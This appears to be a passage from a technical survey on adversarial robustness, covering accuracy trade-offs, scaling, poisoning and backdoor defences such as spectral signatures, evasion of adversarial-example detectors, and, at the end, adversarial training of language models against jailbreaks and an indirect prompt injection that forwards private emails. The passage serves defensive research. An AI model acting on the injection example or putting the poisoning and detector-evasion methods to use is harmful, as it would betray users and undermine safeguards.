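| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 3.50 | 76.36% | 4.4% | 0.5% |
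| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 17.47 | 32.12% | 35.2% | 5.2% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 8.52 | 46.69% | 15.4% | 1.8% |

With the corrected gap of 14.0 points, the break-even share for CIFAR-100 falls from 35% to about 30%. The last column multiplies the benefit by ten, which treats an attacked error as ten times as harmful as an ordinary one. For CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ budget, the break-even share p then satisfies (1 − p) × 7.59 = 10 × p × 53.44, which gives p = 1.4%. The break-even share therefore depends far more on the relative harm of an attacked error than on the uncertainty about whether the architectures match.

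These shares assume that attackers choose inputs at random. TRADES had 19.78% robust accuracy against the selective attacker of Zeng and colleagues. Using that figure with the CIFAR-10 gap raises the break-even share from 12% to about 28%, or from 1.4% to 3.7% when errors under attack are weighted ten times as heavily. The undefended model fails every attack, random or selective, so selective attacks shrink the robustness advantage that TRADES needs to offset its lower clean accuracy.

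Averages are also a poor guide for a developer who can choose the best model. The CIFAR-10 list includes four failed defences with less than 2% robust accuracy. In April 2026, the CIFAR-10 leader on RobustBench had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. Its overall accuracy equals that of an undefended model with 96.0% clean accuracy when attackers alter 3% of inputs, and that of the best undefended model, with 99.5%, when they alter about 7%. For the CIFAR-100 leader, with 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy, the corresponding shares are 11% and 33%.

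Bunzel lists MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model. MeanSparse modifies the CIFAR-10 leader, a trained network, by adding a step that suppresses small variations in its internal features. It has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but RobustBench ranks it second, behind the unmodified network, because an attack adapted to the added step lowers its accuracy to 73.10%. The step therefore adds no robustness that survives the adapted attack. On CIFAR-100, the adapted attack also lowers MeanSparse's accuracy, from 44.78% to 42.25%.

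### Moving the curve or moving along it

A method can narrow the gap in clean accuracy by giving up robustness. Lowering β in TRADES does this, which moves the model to another point on the same trade-off curve. A method shifts the curve itself if it reaches a combination of clean and robust accuracy that retuning the old method could not.

Whether it is worth trading clean accuracy for robustness depends on the share of inputs attacked. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) reports results for a vision transformer pretrained on ordinary photographs. Adversarial training with TRADES gave it 86.24% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 41.38% accuracy under AutoAttack, while MART gave it 75.91% and 44.73%. MART therefore gives higher overall accuracy only when attackers alter more than about three quarters of the inputs.

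A simple baseline for combining two models is to pick one at random for each input. The resulting accuracies lie on the straight line between those of the two models, so a more elaborate combination should do better than that line.

### Stopping before robustness falls

The easiest improvement is to stop training before robust overfitting, a fall in robust test accuracy late in training that Lee and colleagues attribute to memorised labels. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, robust test accuracy peaks immediately after the first cut in the learning rate.

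The remedy for overfitting is early stopping, which means measuring robust accuracy on held-out images during training and keeping the parameters from the best epoch. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) reports that early stopping lowered robust test error from 31.1% to 28.4% in an experiment with an ℓ2 budget of 128/255. It also reports that plain adversarial training with early stopping was as robust as the best methods of the time.

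AutoAttack results support this second result. On RobustBench, the early-stopped model has 85.34% clean and 53.42% robust accuracy, compared with 84.92% and 53.08% for TRADES. The early-stopped model's network is twice as wide, so its small lead is weak evidence that its training method is better, but plain adversarial training had clearly caught up with TRADES. The older model by Mądry and colleagues has 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy. Early stopping explains part of the robustness gap between this model and the early-stopped one, and the wider network may explain some of the rest.

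Earlier comparisons between training losses can mislead if one method was evaluated at its best epoch and the other at its last. A new loss may appear to improve the trade-off between accuracy and robustness only because the baseline was trained for too long.

### More data

More training images have produced the largest gains. The table lists RobustBench's CIFAR-10 results for models with a WideResNet-70-16.

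| Images added to CIFAR-10 | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Extra real images | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 1 million generated images | 2021 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million generated images | 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million images from better generators | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The first two rows give the cleanest comparison because they come from the same paper. Extra images raised clean accuracy by 5.8 points and robust accuracy by 8.7. On CIFAR-100, the gains were 8.3 and 6.9 points. Clean and robust accuracy both rose much more than with any of the example-weighting methods, so the extra images clearly moved the trade-off curve.

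The other rows also differ in their training recipes, but training on 50 million images from the later generators gave better results on both measures than training on 100 million from an earlier one. Generated images suit adversarial training because a generator trained on a small collection can supply as many new examples as the developer has the resources to use. RobustBench does not count these images as extra data, so its "no extra data" label is misleading for anyone comparing training costs.

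Network size matters less. When both networks were trained with extra real images, moving from a WideResNet-28-10 to the much larger WideResNet-70-16 raised clean accuracy from 89.48% to 91.10% and robust accuracy from 62.76% to 65.87%.

### How far scaling can go

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how the amount of data, network size and image quality jointly affect adversarial robustness. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images from seven generator settings of different quality. They measured quality by FID, a score for how far the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones, so lower is better.

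For perfect images, with an FID of zero, their main formula for the loss is

A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The loss here is the TRADES loss with β = 5, so it includes clean and attacked performance. Poorer images raise E, from 0.48 for perfect ones to 0.56 at an FID of 1.76. The fitted formula also predicted losses well for two generator settings that they had left out of the fit.

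The fits suggested that the previous leader's network was too large for its amount of data. A network with 79 million parameters, trained with the same compute, reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the previous leader, which had 267 million parameters. Clean accuracy was almost the same (93.11% versus 93.25%). The current leader used more compute in a similar way, with 300 million distinct generated images. It improved accuracy under AutoAttack and raised clean accuracy by less than half a point.

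The same formulas predict that further scaling will soon become impractical. Robust accuracy approaches a ceiling near 90%, and getting there would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for training the leading model. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that 25,000 of the top AI chips of 2024 would need roughly 3,000 years to do that much computation. These predictions extrapolate far beyond the experiments and assume no better training method or architecture. Still, they show that current methods will not close the gap through more compute alone.

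Bartoldson and colleagues also looked for the cause of the ceiling. AutoAttack fooled the leading model on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions and judged 727 of them invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people saw the same wrong object as the network. An attack at 8/255 can therefore sometimes change what an image shows, as Balaji and colleagues had suggested with their bird that resembled a deer.

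If the three people would have classified the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. This agreement is weak evidence, because there were only three people and they also made mistakes on unaltered versions of the difficult images. The attacks also targeted only one network, and attacks on a more robust one might fool people more often. Removing the invalid images raises the leader's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, so they account for about a fifth of its apparent shortfall from perfect robustness.

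### Combining a robust and an ordinary model

The scaling experiments try to make one network accurate on both clean and attacked images. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) instead combine a robust classifier with an ordinary one in *MixedNUTS*, without retraining either. The method relies on their observation that many robust models are much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even if the right answers are on attacked images and the wrong ones on clean images. Ordinary models lack this property and are often very confident in wrong answers under attack.

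The combined probability for each class is

(1 − α) × (ordinary model's probability) + α × (robust model's probability),

with α between 1/2 and 1. MixedNUTS first rounds the ordinary model's output so that its preferred class gets 100%. The robust model's answer is then certain to prevail if its lead over every other class is greater than (1 − α) / α. With α = 0.8, the required lead is 0.25.

Suppose the combined score gives the ordinary model a weight of 0.2 and the robust model a weight of 0.8. On a clean photograph of a cat, the ordinary model gives "cat" 100%, while the robust model wrongly ranks "dog" (35%) above "cat" (30%). The combined scores are 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.44 for "cat" and 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.28 for "dog", so the ordinary model corrects the robust model's mistake. If an attack makes the ordinary model give "truck" 100%, while the robust model gives "cat" 60% and "truck" 10%,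 the combined scores are 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.48 for "cat" and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.28 for "truck", so the combined answer is still "cat".

MixedNUTS also transforms the robust model's logits to widen the difference between confident and hesitant answers. It standardises them, pushes the low ones towards zero and raises the results to a power. Three numbers control this transformation, and MixedNUTS searches 512 combinations of them for the one that lets the ordinary model correct the most mistakes on clean inputs while keeping a chosen share, such as 98.5%, of the robust model's correct answers under attack. The search needs the attack to run only once, so a developer can choose a different share and get a new balance in seconds, whereas changing β in TRADES requires training another model.

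| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Robust model alone | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | Robust model alone | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | MixedNUTS | 83.08% | 41.80% |

The robust accuracies of MixedNUTS come from a version of AutoAttack adapted to the combined model. On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS gains 7.86 points on clean images and loses 0.87 under attack, so its expected error is lower than the robust model's unless attackers alter more than 90% of inputs. On CIFAR-10, that threshold is 59%. On ImageNet, MixedNUTS made 12% fewer errors than the robust model on clean images and 2.6% more under attack.

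Although robust accuracy fell slightly, the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy improved. On CIFAR-100, choosing at random between a robust model and an ordinary one for each input would have required using the ordinary model for at least 38% of inputs to reach 83.08% clean accuracy, even if that model matched the best known clean accuracy of 96.08%. Robust accuracy would then have fallen to about 27% if the ordinary model failed every attack.

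Bai and colleagues also combined two TRADES models, trained at β = 0 and β = 6, and tested the combination on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. It balanced accuracy and robustness better than single TRADES models trained at intermediate values of β. A single TRADES model as large as the combination did no better than the smaller single models, although its training settings may not have suited its size.

Some of the gain in the main tests comes from the additional images that the ordinary models had learned from. The system must also store and run two networks, and it uses at least a quarter more computation per image than a leading robust model.

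### Smaller changes to training

*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, April 2026) examined how to treat training images near the decision boundary, defined as those that the model classifies correctly but that an attack with a tenth of the usual budget can make it misclassify. Reducing the attack budget on these images to a tenth, or to zero, hardly affected final robustness, and a suitable reduction raised clean accuracy. Reducing it on the other images sharply reduced robustness. The experiment trained the model on misclassified images without attacking them, so the finding applies only to images that the model already classifies correctly.

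Their method, RAAT, uses a smaller fixed budget for boundary images and adds a consistency term. The program makes two altered copies of an image, such as different crops, and attacks both. It then blends the attacked copies and trains the network to give the blend the same mixture of predictions that it gives the two unattacked copies. The results for an 18-layer network were:

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
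|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 82.92% | 46.74% | 56.56% | 25.02% |
| Older consistency method (Cons-AT) | 83.42% | 47.72% | 58.53% | 25.39% |
| RAAT | 83.69% | 47.94% | 58.53% | 25.65% |
| RAAT++ | 79.70% | 47.50% | 53.12% | 25.32% |

RAAT improves the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, but only by about one or two points over plain adversarial training. Its lead over the older consistency method is no larger than the variation between runs, so most of the gain may come from consistency and little from the smaller budgets. RAAT++, which uses a loss like MART's, does better than RAAT under PGD but worse on both measures in the table. On a larger CIFAR-10 network, RAAT++ traded 4.7 points of clean accuracy for 0.3 points under AutoAttack, compared with RAAT.

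Adding RAAT to one of the strongest existing training recipes raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.09% to 82.76% and AutoAttack accuracy from 50.72% to 51.65%. Both gains are small compared with the effect of more data.

### Updating only a few parameters

Sparse fine-tuning, from October 2026, starts with a network already trained on ordinary images. Adversarial training that changes only the parameters robustness depends on might preserve the network's accuracy on such images. Wang, Ding and Wang found that 5% of a vision transformer's parameters received 67.7% of the total gradient during adversarial training. Setting those parameters to zero in the trained network lowered accuracy under PGD attacks from 43.60% to 3.70%, while zeroing a random 5% lowered it only to 39.48%.

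Their method, SAFT, first runs one epoch of adversarial training to find the parameters with the largest gradients. It then updates only those and leaves the others at their original values. They compared it with full adversarial training and with LoRA, a common way to save memory by training small added matrices instead of the network's own parameters. On CIFAR-10, the largest of the standard vision transformers they tested gave these results:

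| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.26% | 0.00% |
| Full adversarial training | 85.04% | 41.16% |
| LoRA | 79.51% | 38.63% |
| SAFT | 82.55% | 41.61% |

SAFT is clearly better than LoRA, but it does not preserve clean accuracy as hoped. Compared with full adversarial training, it loses 2.5 points on clean images and gains less than half a point under AutoAttack, so it is better only when attackers alter more than about 85% of inputs. On two other transformers, it did worse than full training on both measures. With the TRADES loss, it instead gained 0.8 points of clean accuracy and lost 0.3 points under AutoAttack.

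The practical benefit is lower peak memory use, which fell from 6.55 to 5.58 gibibytes. Training took the same time because the program still computes every gradient. The experiment also gives an estimate of the accuracy loss that avoids the matching problems in VanillaBench, because the ordinary and robust models have the same architecture and earlier training. Full adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 11.2 points, which puts the break-even share at about 21%.

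## What if the training data itself has been manipulated?

Adversarial training assumes that the training data is sound and that only later inputs will be manipulated. An attacker who can contribute to the training set can poison it by mislabelling some examples or by planting a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model give a chosen answer whenever an input contains a certain trigger, such as a coloured pixel. Many defences against poisoning also use example weights, but in the opposite way, lowering the weight of suspicious examples or dropping them. The suspicious examples are often those that the model gets wrong.

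### One batch, two opposite rules

The table adds a photograph of a dog that someone labelled "cat" to the safe, borderline and fooled examples from earlier sections. Under attack, the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.95 and "cat" 0.05, so the recorded label has a margin of −0.9. The table compares Zeng's margin rule, exp(−2 × margin), with the sign-reversed version, exp(2 × margin), which a simple filter might use.

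| Example | Margin | Loss | Share of weight, margin rule | Share of weight, sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.8 | 0.11 | 2.1% | 73.8% |
| Borderline | 0.1 | 0.60 | 8.4% | 18.2% |
| Fooled | −0.5 | 1.39 | 27.8% | 5.5% |
| Mislabelled | −0.9 | 3.00 | 61.8% | 2.5% |

The margin alone can't distinguish a mislabeled example from a correctly labeled one that fools the model. The margin rule puts over three fifths of the batch's weight on a dog labeled as a cat, which teaches the model the wrong label. The reversed rule avoids this but almost ignores the fooled example, which may be worth learning from.

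GAIRAT, which weights examples by the number of PGD steps needed to fool the model, has the same problem. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), including all six of GAIRAT's creators, found in *Understanding the Interaction of Adversarial Training with Noisy Labels* that an example that needs only one step is probably mislabelled. GAIRAT gives such an example almost the maximum weight.

They explain that adversarial training smooths the model's answers. A wrongly labelled image usually sits among many correctly labelled ones. Ordinary training can fit the wrong label by changing the model's answer only in a small region around that image. Adversarial training instead pushes the model to give the same answer throughout a box around every image, so the model follows the correctly labelled majority and the mislabelled image stays easy to attack. This also makes adversarial training less prone to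 memorising wrong labels, although *Nrat* reports that adversarial training still typically performs worse as the share of wrong labels rises.

### High loss

Networks learn simple, widespread patterns first, so examples that contradict those patterns still have a high loss early in training. A filter can keep the low-loss examples (a weight of 1) and either drop the rest (a weight of 0) or relabel them.

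The right cut-off depends on how many labels are wrong and in what way. When Zhu and colleagues switched 40% of CIFAR-10's labels to a neighbouring class, the losses of correctly and wrongly labelled images overlapped, although the step counts still separated them. Like losses, step counts can mislead when images are rare. Correctly labelled images with low counts often had odd shapes or confusing backgrounds. Zhu and colleagues therefore relabel an image only if its step count is low and its loss is high.

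*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar difficulty with bird photographs in which most waterbirds appear against water. A waterbird on land has a high loss and is valuable because it teaches the model to use the bird instead of the background. A landbird with the wrong label also has a high loss, so methods that favour high-loss examples favour both.

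An attacker can also produce poisoned data with a low loss. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) tested an attack that shifts each training image slightly to make its correct label easier to predict. When all images in a class received the same shift, an ordinary network learned the shift instead of the objects and classified only 13.58% of clean test images correctly. A filter that drops high-loss examples would probably keep most of this data.

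### Learned weights for wrong labels

Instead of a fixed cut-off, training can learn how far to trust hard examples. Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues (2025), in *LiLAW*, do this with three adjustable numbers, α, β and δ. Let s be the model's probability for the recorded label and m its highest probability for any label. The weight is

w = σ(αs − m) + σ(m − βs) + exp(−(δs − m)² / 2),

where σ is the sigmoid function and α ≥ δ ≥ β ≥ 1. The first term mainly serves easy examples, where the model confidently agrees with the label. The second serves hard ones, where it confidently disagrees, and the third those in between. After each training batch, the program adjusts the three numbers with one gradient step that lowers the weighted loss on a validation batch, whose labels may also contain errors.

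With α = 5 and β = δ = 1, values chosen for illustration, the four examples get 28%, 28%, 24% and 20% of the weight. The example with the wrong label gets the least but still has plenty of influence, and the formula can't reduce it much further. The weight is about 1.61 for any α, β and δ when the model is certain that the recorded label is wrong, and between 1 and 2.5 when it is certain that the label is right.

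Moturu and colleagues report better accuracy with several kinds of label noise, especially at high noise levels, but label noise differs from a deliberate attack. Their theoretical analysis assumes that the true label remains the most common one in each class, and random errors tend to cancel out. An attacker can put all the wrong labels on one kind of image, so that they reinforce each other, and may poison the validation data in the same way.

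In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) studied how much damage a determined attacker can do when the defender removes outliers before training. Models trained on two image datasets held up well even with a simple filter. On a dataset of film reviews, however, 3% poisoned data could raise the test error from 12% to 23%.

### Gradients that disagree with trusted data

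A defence can use a small set of examples that the developer has checked as an independent reference. It can compare each training example's gradient with the average gradient on this trusted set, much as BiLAW does with held-out images. One simple rule weights each example by the cosine of the angle between the two gradients and sets negative values to zero.

Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026), in *ANML*, describe two earlier defences for models that many parties train together. FLTrust compares each party's update with one computed from trusted data. Krum needs no trusted data and gives better scores to gradients that lie close to their nearest neighbours. With 100 parties, of which at most ten are dishonest, it compares each gradient with 88 neighbours. If it used only five, ten almost identical poisoned gradients would get the best scores.

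The training examples that plant a backdoor are hard to catch with a trusted set that lacks the trigger, because the backdoor leaves accuracy on ordinary images unchanged.

Zahn and colleagues combine gradient scores with scores based on outside information, such as a contributor's record and whether anyone has verified the data. Multiplying the two scores did up to 85% worse than Krum when the outside information was random. Their improved version returns to Krum when the two scores correlate weakly. They say its robustness is guaranteed, but the proof covers only the cases where it falls back on an existing rule, not those where it blends the scores.

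Jo and colleagues compare the examples themselves with a trusted set. Their method calculates the smallest total distance needed to move the training data onto the trusted data, and gives less weight to examples that increase that distance. It matches examples only with trusted ones that have the same label. A landbird labelled "waterbird" is therefore compared with real waterbirds and matches them poorly, while a waterbird on land finds close matches if the trusted set includes other waterbirds on land.

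### Unusual internal representations

On poisoned examples, the trigger alone is enough to predict the label, so training tends to amplify it in the network's internal representations, the lists of numbers that its later layers compute for each input. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use this trace in a filter:

1. Train a network on all the data.
2. For each label, collect the representations of its examples and subtract their average.
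3. Find the direction in which they vary most, known as the top singular vector.
4. Score each example by the square of its position along that direction.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples expected, and retrain from scratch.

Suppose a class has 95 clean examples, whose representations have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and five poisoned ones shifted by 11 in one direction. The variance is about 6.7 along the shift and 1 perpendicular to it, so the third step finds the direction of the shift. The poisoned examples then score about 110 on average, and the clean ones about 1.3.

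Tran and colleagues added mislabelled images, each with a small mark, to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000 images. The table gives the share of marked test images that the network put in the attacker's class.

| Attack | Poisoned images | Success before filtering | Poisoned images left | Success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planes labelled "bird" | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% |
| Planes labelled "bird" | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% |
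| Cars labelled "cat" | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% |
| Horses labelled "deer" | 250 | 99.3% | 0 | 1.1% |

Little of the backdoor remains, since even a network trained on clean data makes the same mistake on 1.2% of marked planes. The filter missed the most poisoned images where the backdoor had worked least well, presumably because the trace was weaker. Because the filter runs on every class, it removes 3,750 images in total if the developer expects up to 250 poisoned ones. At least 3,500 of those removed are clean, but losing them did not noticeably lower accuracy on clean images.

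The filter fails when poisoned and clean representations lie close together. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports that the filter found no poisoned images in most of the cases tested, even when the defender knew which class to search. Small amounts of poison are also harder to find. Tran and colleagues' guarantee requires the squared distance between the average poisoned and average clean representations to be at least 6σ² divided by the poisoned share, where σ² limits the variance within each group. The distance must therefore be at least about 11σ when 5% of the data is poisoned and 24.5σ when 1% is. Attacks can succeed with shares this small. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports a 100% success rate against models of computer code with 1% poisoned data.

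### When adversarial training itself protects

Adversarial training can protect against poisoning if the attacker only shifts correctly labelled images by small amounts. Tao and colleagues prove that if no image has moved by more than ε,

(standard risk on the original data) ≤ (adversarial risk on the poisoned data).

Each original image lies within ε of its poisoned version, so the highest loss within ε of the poisoned image is at least as high as the loss on the original. Lowering the adversarial risk on the poisoned data therefore lowers an upper bound on the average loss on the original images. The table gives accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images for an 18-layer network trained on poisoned images, with ε = 8/255.

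| Training | No poisoning | Shifts towards a wrong class | Helpful shift, same for whole class | Random pattern, same for whole class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.62% | 15.70% | 13.58% | 10.12% |
| Plain adversarial training | 85.18% | 84.18% | 83.18% | 84.57% |
| GAIRAT | 81.90% | 79.61% | 82.81% | 82.28% |

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 9.4 points if the training data are clean and raises it by 74 points if they carry the random patterns. Judged on clean accuracy alone, it is worthwhile once the chance of such poisoning exceeds about 11%. GAIRAT's steep weights do no better than plain adversarial training in any column.

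The budget has to suit the attack. In another test, a budget that was too small left much of the damage in place, and one that was too large slightly reduced accuracy. The best budgets were somewhat smaller than the attacker's, so the theorem is stricter than necessary in practice.

The theorem does not cover wrong labels or triggers that exceed the budget. Allowing a single pixel to take any value already requires a very large ε under the ℓ∞ norm. Tao and colleagues cite experiments in which adversarial training made backdoors stronger. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, found that the outcome depends on how the training images are changed. Training on spatially altered images gave notable protection against backdoors that use a visible patch. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) adapts adversarial training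 to poisoning and reports stronger protection with a smaller loss in performance. The defender can use this method without knowing the trigger but must still choose a budget.

Adversarial training can also create wrong labels, because it keeps an image's original label even when an attack changes what the image shows. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) links this to robust overfitting.

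### Can clean data dilute the poison?

Adding clean data seems like a simple remedy, and it sometimes works. Tao and colleagues found that ordinary training on photographs of house numbers recovered more accuracy as they added more clean images.

Adding clean data to a poisoned training set can also backfire. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in small models that poisoned data with little effect on its own can create a hidden backdoor once the training set also contains clean, contrasting data. In one test, the attacker had mislabelled images of some digits and marked them with a patch. The resulting classifier made the attacker's intended mistake on 9.8% of patched images of other digits. Adding clean images of the poisoned digits raised this to 60.5%, while adding the same number of clean images of the other digits lowered it to 6.2%.

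Clean data may help the network learn to respond to the patch. If every example of certain digits has both the patch and the wrong label, the network can associate that label with either the digits or the patch. Clean examples of the same digits have the correct label, so the network learns to associate the wrong label with the patch, including on digits that the attacker did not poison.

Diluting poisoned data with clean data is therefore not a dependable defence. A batch of data that seems harmless when tested alone may cause harm in the full training set, so developers need to test models trained on the actual mixture. Removing poisoned examples is still worthwhile, because in the paper's language-model experiments the backdoor needed a minimum number of them, however much clean data there was. Clarke and colleagues built the poisoned data themselves and did not test large models. Several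 earlier studies found that clean data weakened poisoning or made no difference.

### Rejecting manipulated inputs at use

A developer can also leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector that rejects adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors. Six were much less effective than previously believed, even against attackers who did not know a detector was present. Against attackers who knew everything about the detector, five gave no extra robustness, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images.

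Two of the detectors were networks trained to recognise attacks. They caught at least 98% of attacks on handwritten digits when the attacker didn't know about them. On CIFAR-10, catching 70% of attacks meant also rejecting 40% of clean images. At those rates, if 1% of inputs were attacks, fewer than 2% of the rejected images would be attacks.

Carlini and Wagner evaded one of these detector networks by merging it with the classifier into a single model with an extra class, "adversarial". The extra class's logit is the classifier's highest logit multiplied by one plus the detector's output. That output is positive when the detector classifies the input as adversarial. If the highest logit is 5, an output of 0.2 gives the extra class a logit of 6 and the merged model rejects the input, while an output of −0.2 gives it a logit of 4 and the input passes. A standard attack on the merged model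 succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than before.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a general reason for doubt. He proves that a detector robust at budget ε can be turned into a classifier that is at least as robust at ε/2. The classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on the input. If it accepts the input, return its label.
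2. If it rejects the input, search within ε/2 for an input that it accepts, and return that label.

Suppose the detector handles an image x robustly and an attacker moves x by at most ε/2. The search can always succeed, because x is within ε/2 of the altered image and the detector accepts x. Anything the search finds is at most ε from x, where the detector either rejects inputs or labels them correctly, so the returned label is correct.

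The search is far too slow for practical use, but it needs no extra training data. Since lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than lack of computation, Tramèr argues that a claim of strong detection should be as surprising as the matching claim about classification. He checked 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 implied classifiers far better than any known. One paper claimed 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45, where the best classifier reached 30%. Most of the 14 papers had not tested their detectors against attacks adapted to them.

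Tsipras and colleagues proved a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. It carries over to detectors, but only at twice the perturbation budget. Tramèr writes that it is half, which does not follow from the theorem. The argument also does not cover attacks with visible patches, because the usual measure of a patch's size is not a true distance.

Results with mathematical guarantees fit the theory closely. A certified classifier reached 39% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 4/255, and a later certified detector reached 37% at 8/255. Being able to reject inputs therefore seems to roughly double the budget a model can handle at similar accuracy. Classifiers have still not reached the accuracy implied by the boldest detector claims. One 2018 detector was claimed to reach at least 81% at 20/255, which implies a classifier with 81% at 10/255. In April 2026, the leading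 CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench had 73.71% at the easier budget of 8/255.

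## How is adversarial risk weighted when training language models?

Text has no natural equivalent of a small ε. A photograph still shows the same thing when every colour value changes by eight levels, but changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and a complete rewrite can preserve it. An attacker can therefore send a language model any prompt. Finding attacks is also slow. Words come from a fixed vocabulary, so PGD can't change a prompt in small steps, and an attack has to try one candidate text after another.

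An error is also defined differently for language models than for image classifiers. A robust image classifier must give the same label before and after an attack. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety training for language models instead requires harmless output, whatever the prompt. The model also writes its output piece by piece, so an answer can begin safely and turn harmful later. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) warns that a model that always opens with a refusal looks perfectly safe in ordinary tests, even if it can't correct an unsafe answer once it has started one.

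### Two kinds of attack, two kinds of error

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and disguises a harmful request to get an answthat the developer trained the model to refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, the user is honest, and the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for the user. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, give the example of a user who asks for a summary of new emails, one of which contains instructions to forward private messages to the attacker.

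For both, the usual measure of robustness is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed. The counterpart of lost clean accuracy is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. A defence can also lower the model's scores on ordinary tasks.

With images, every mistake on a clean input also counts as a mistake under attack. With jailbreaks, the two errors occur on different requests. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of 0% and an over-refusal rate of 100%. If a share p of requests are jailbreaks and both errors cost the same, the expected error is

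(1 − p) × over-refusal rate + p × attack success rate.

A defence that raises over-refusal by *a* points and lowers attack success by *b* points is then worthwhile when *p* exceeds *a* / (*a* + *b*), the same rule as for classifiers.

### A typical loss

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, train with a loss of three terms:

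Adversarial risk can be weighted through the coefficients of a training loss, such as − α₁ · log p(safe answer | attacked prompt) + α₂ · log p(harmful answer | attacked prompt) − α₃ · log p(good answer | ordinary prompt). Minimizing this loss trains the model to give safe answers rather than harmful ones to attacked prompts, and good answers to ordinary prompts. Raising α₁ and α₂ relative to α₃ puts more weight on adversarial risk.

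The first two terms make the model more likely to refuse an attacked prompt and less likely to comply with it. The third preserves the model's usefulness. The weights α₁ and α₂ are 0.5 and α₃ is 1, and training uses seven ordinary examples for each harmful one. An earlier method, R2D2, had the same three terms, and its creators found that without the third, the model could end up refusing every prompt.

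The middle term needs care because it has no lower limit. Cutting the probability of a harmful answer from 1% to 0.0001% hardly matters in practice, but it lowers the weighted loss by 4.6. Raising the probability of a good answer from 50% to 100% lowers the loss by only 0.69. In early experiments by Xhonneux and colleagues, models stopped answering harmless requests when this term dominated, so the researchers remove almost all of its effect beyond a threshold.

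Hu and colleagues replace the third term with λ · KL(original model ‖ trained model) on ordinary prompts. This divergence compares the trained model with the original, so a larger λ protects ordinary performance, whereas a larger β in TRADES adds robustness. Developers choose such weights by experiment. For example, *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tests several values of its trade-off weight and uses 1.

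### Attacking embeddings

A language model first converts each token (a word or part of one) into a list of numbers called an embedding. Embeddings can change by small amounts, so PGD and ε are usable again. Xhonneux and colleagues run ten steps of the attack and let each embedding move by up to ε in the ℓ2 norm. For some models, they set ε to about 5% of the average embedding's size. The altered embeddings match no real words, so no user could send them. The method therefore depends on whether resistance to these embeddings carries over to real prompts.

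Finding one such attack takes 20 passes through the network, compared with 2,570 for the word-level attacks in R2D2. A training step takes 3.2 seconds instead of 26 minutes.

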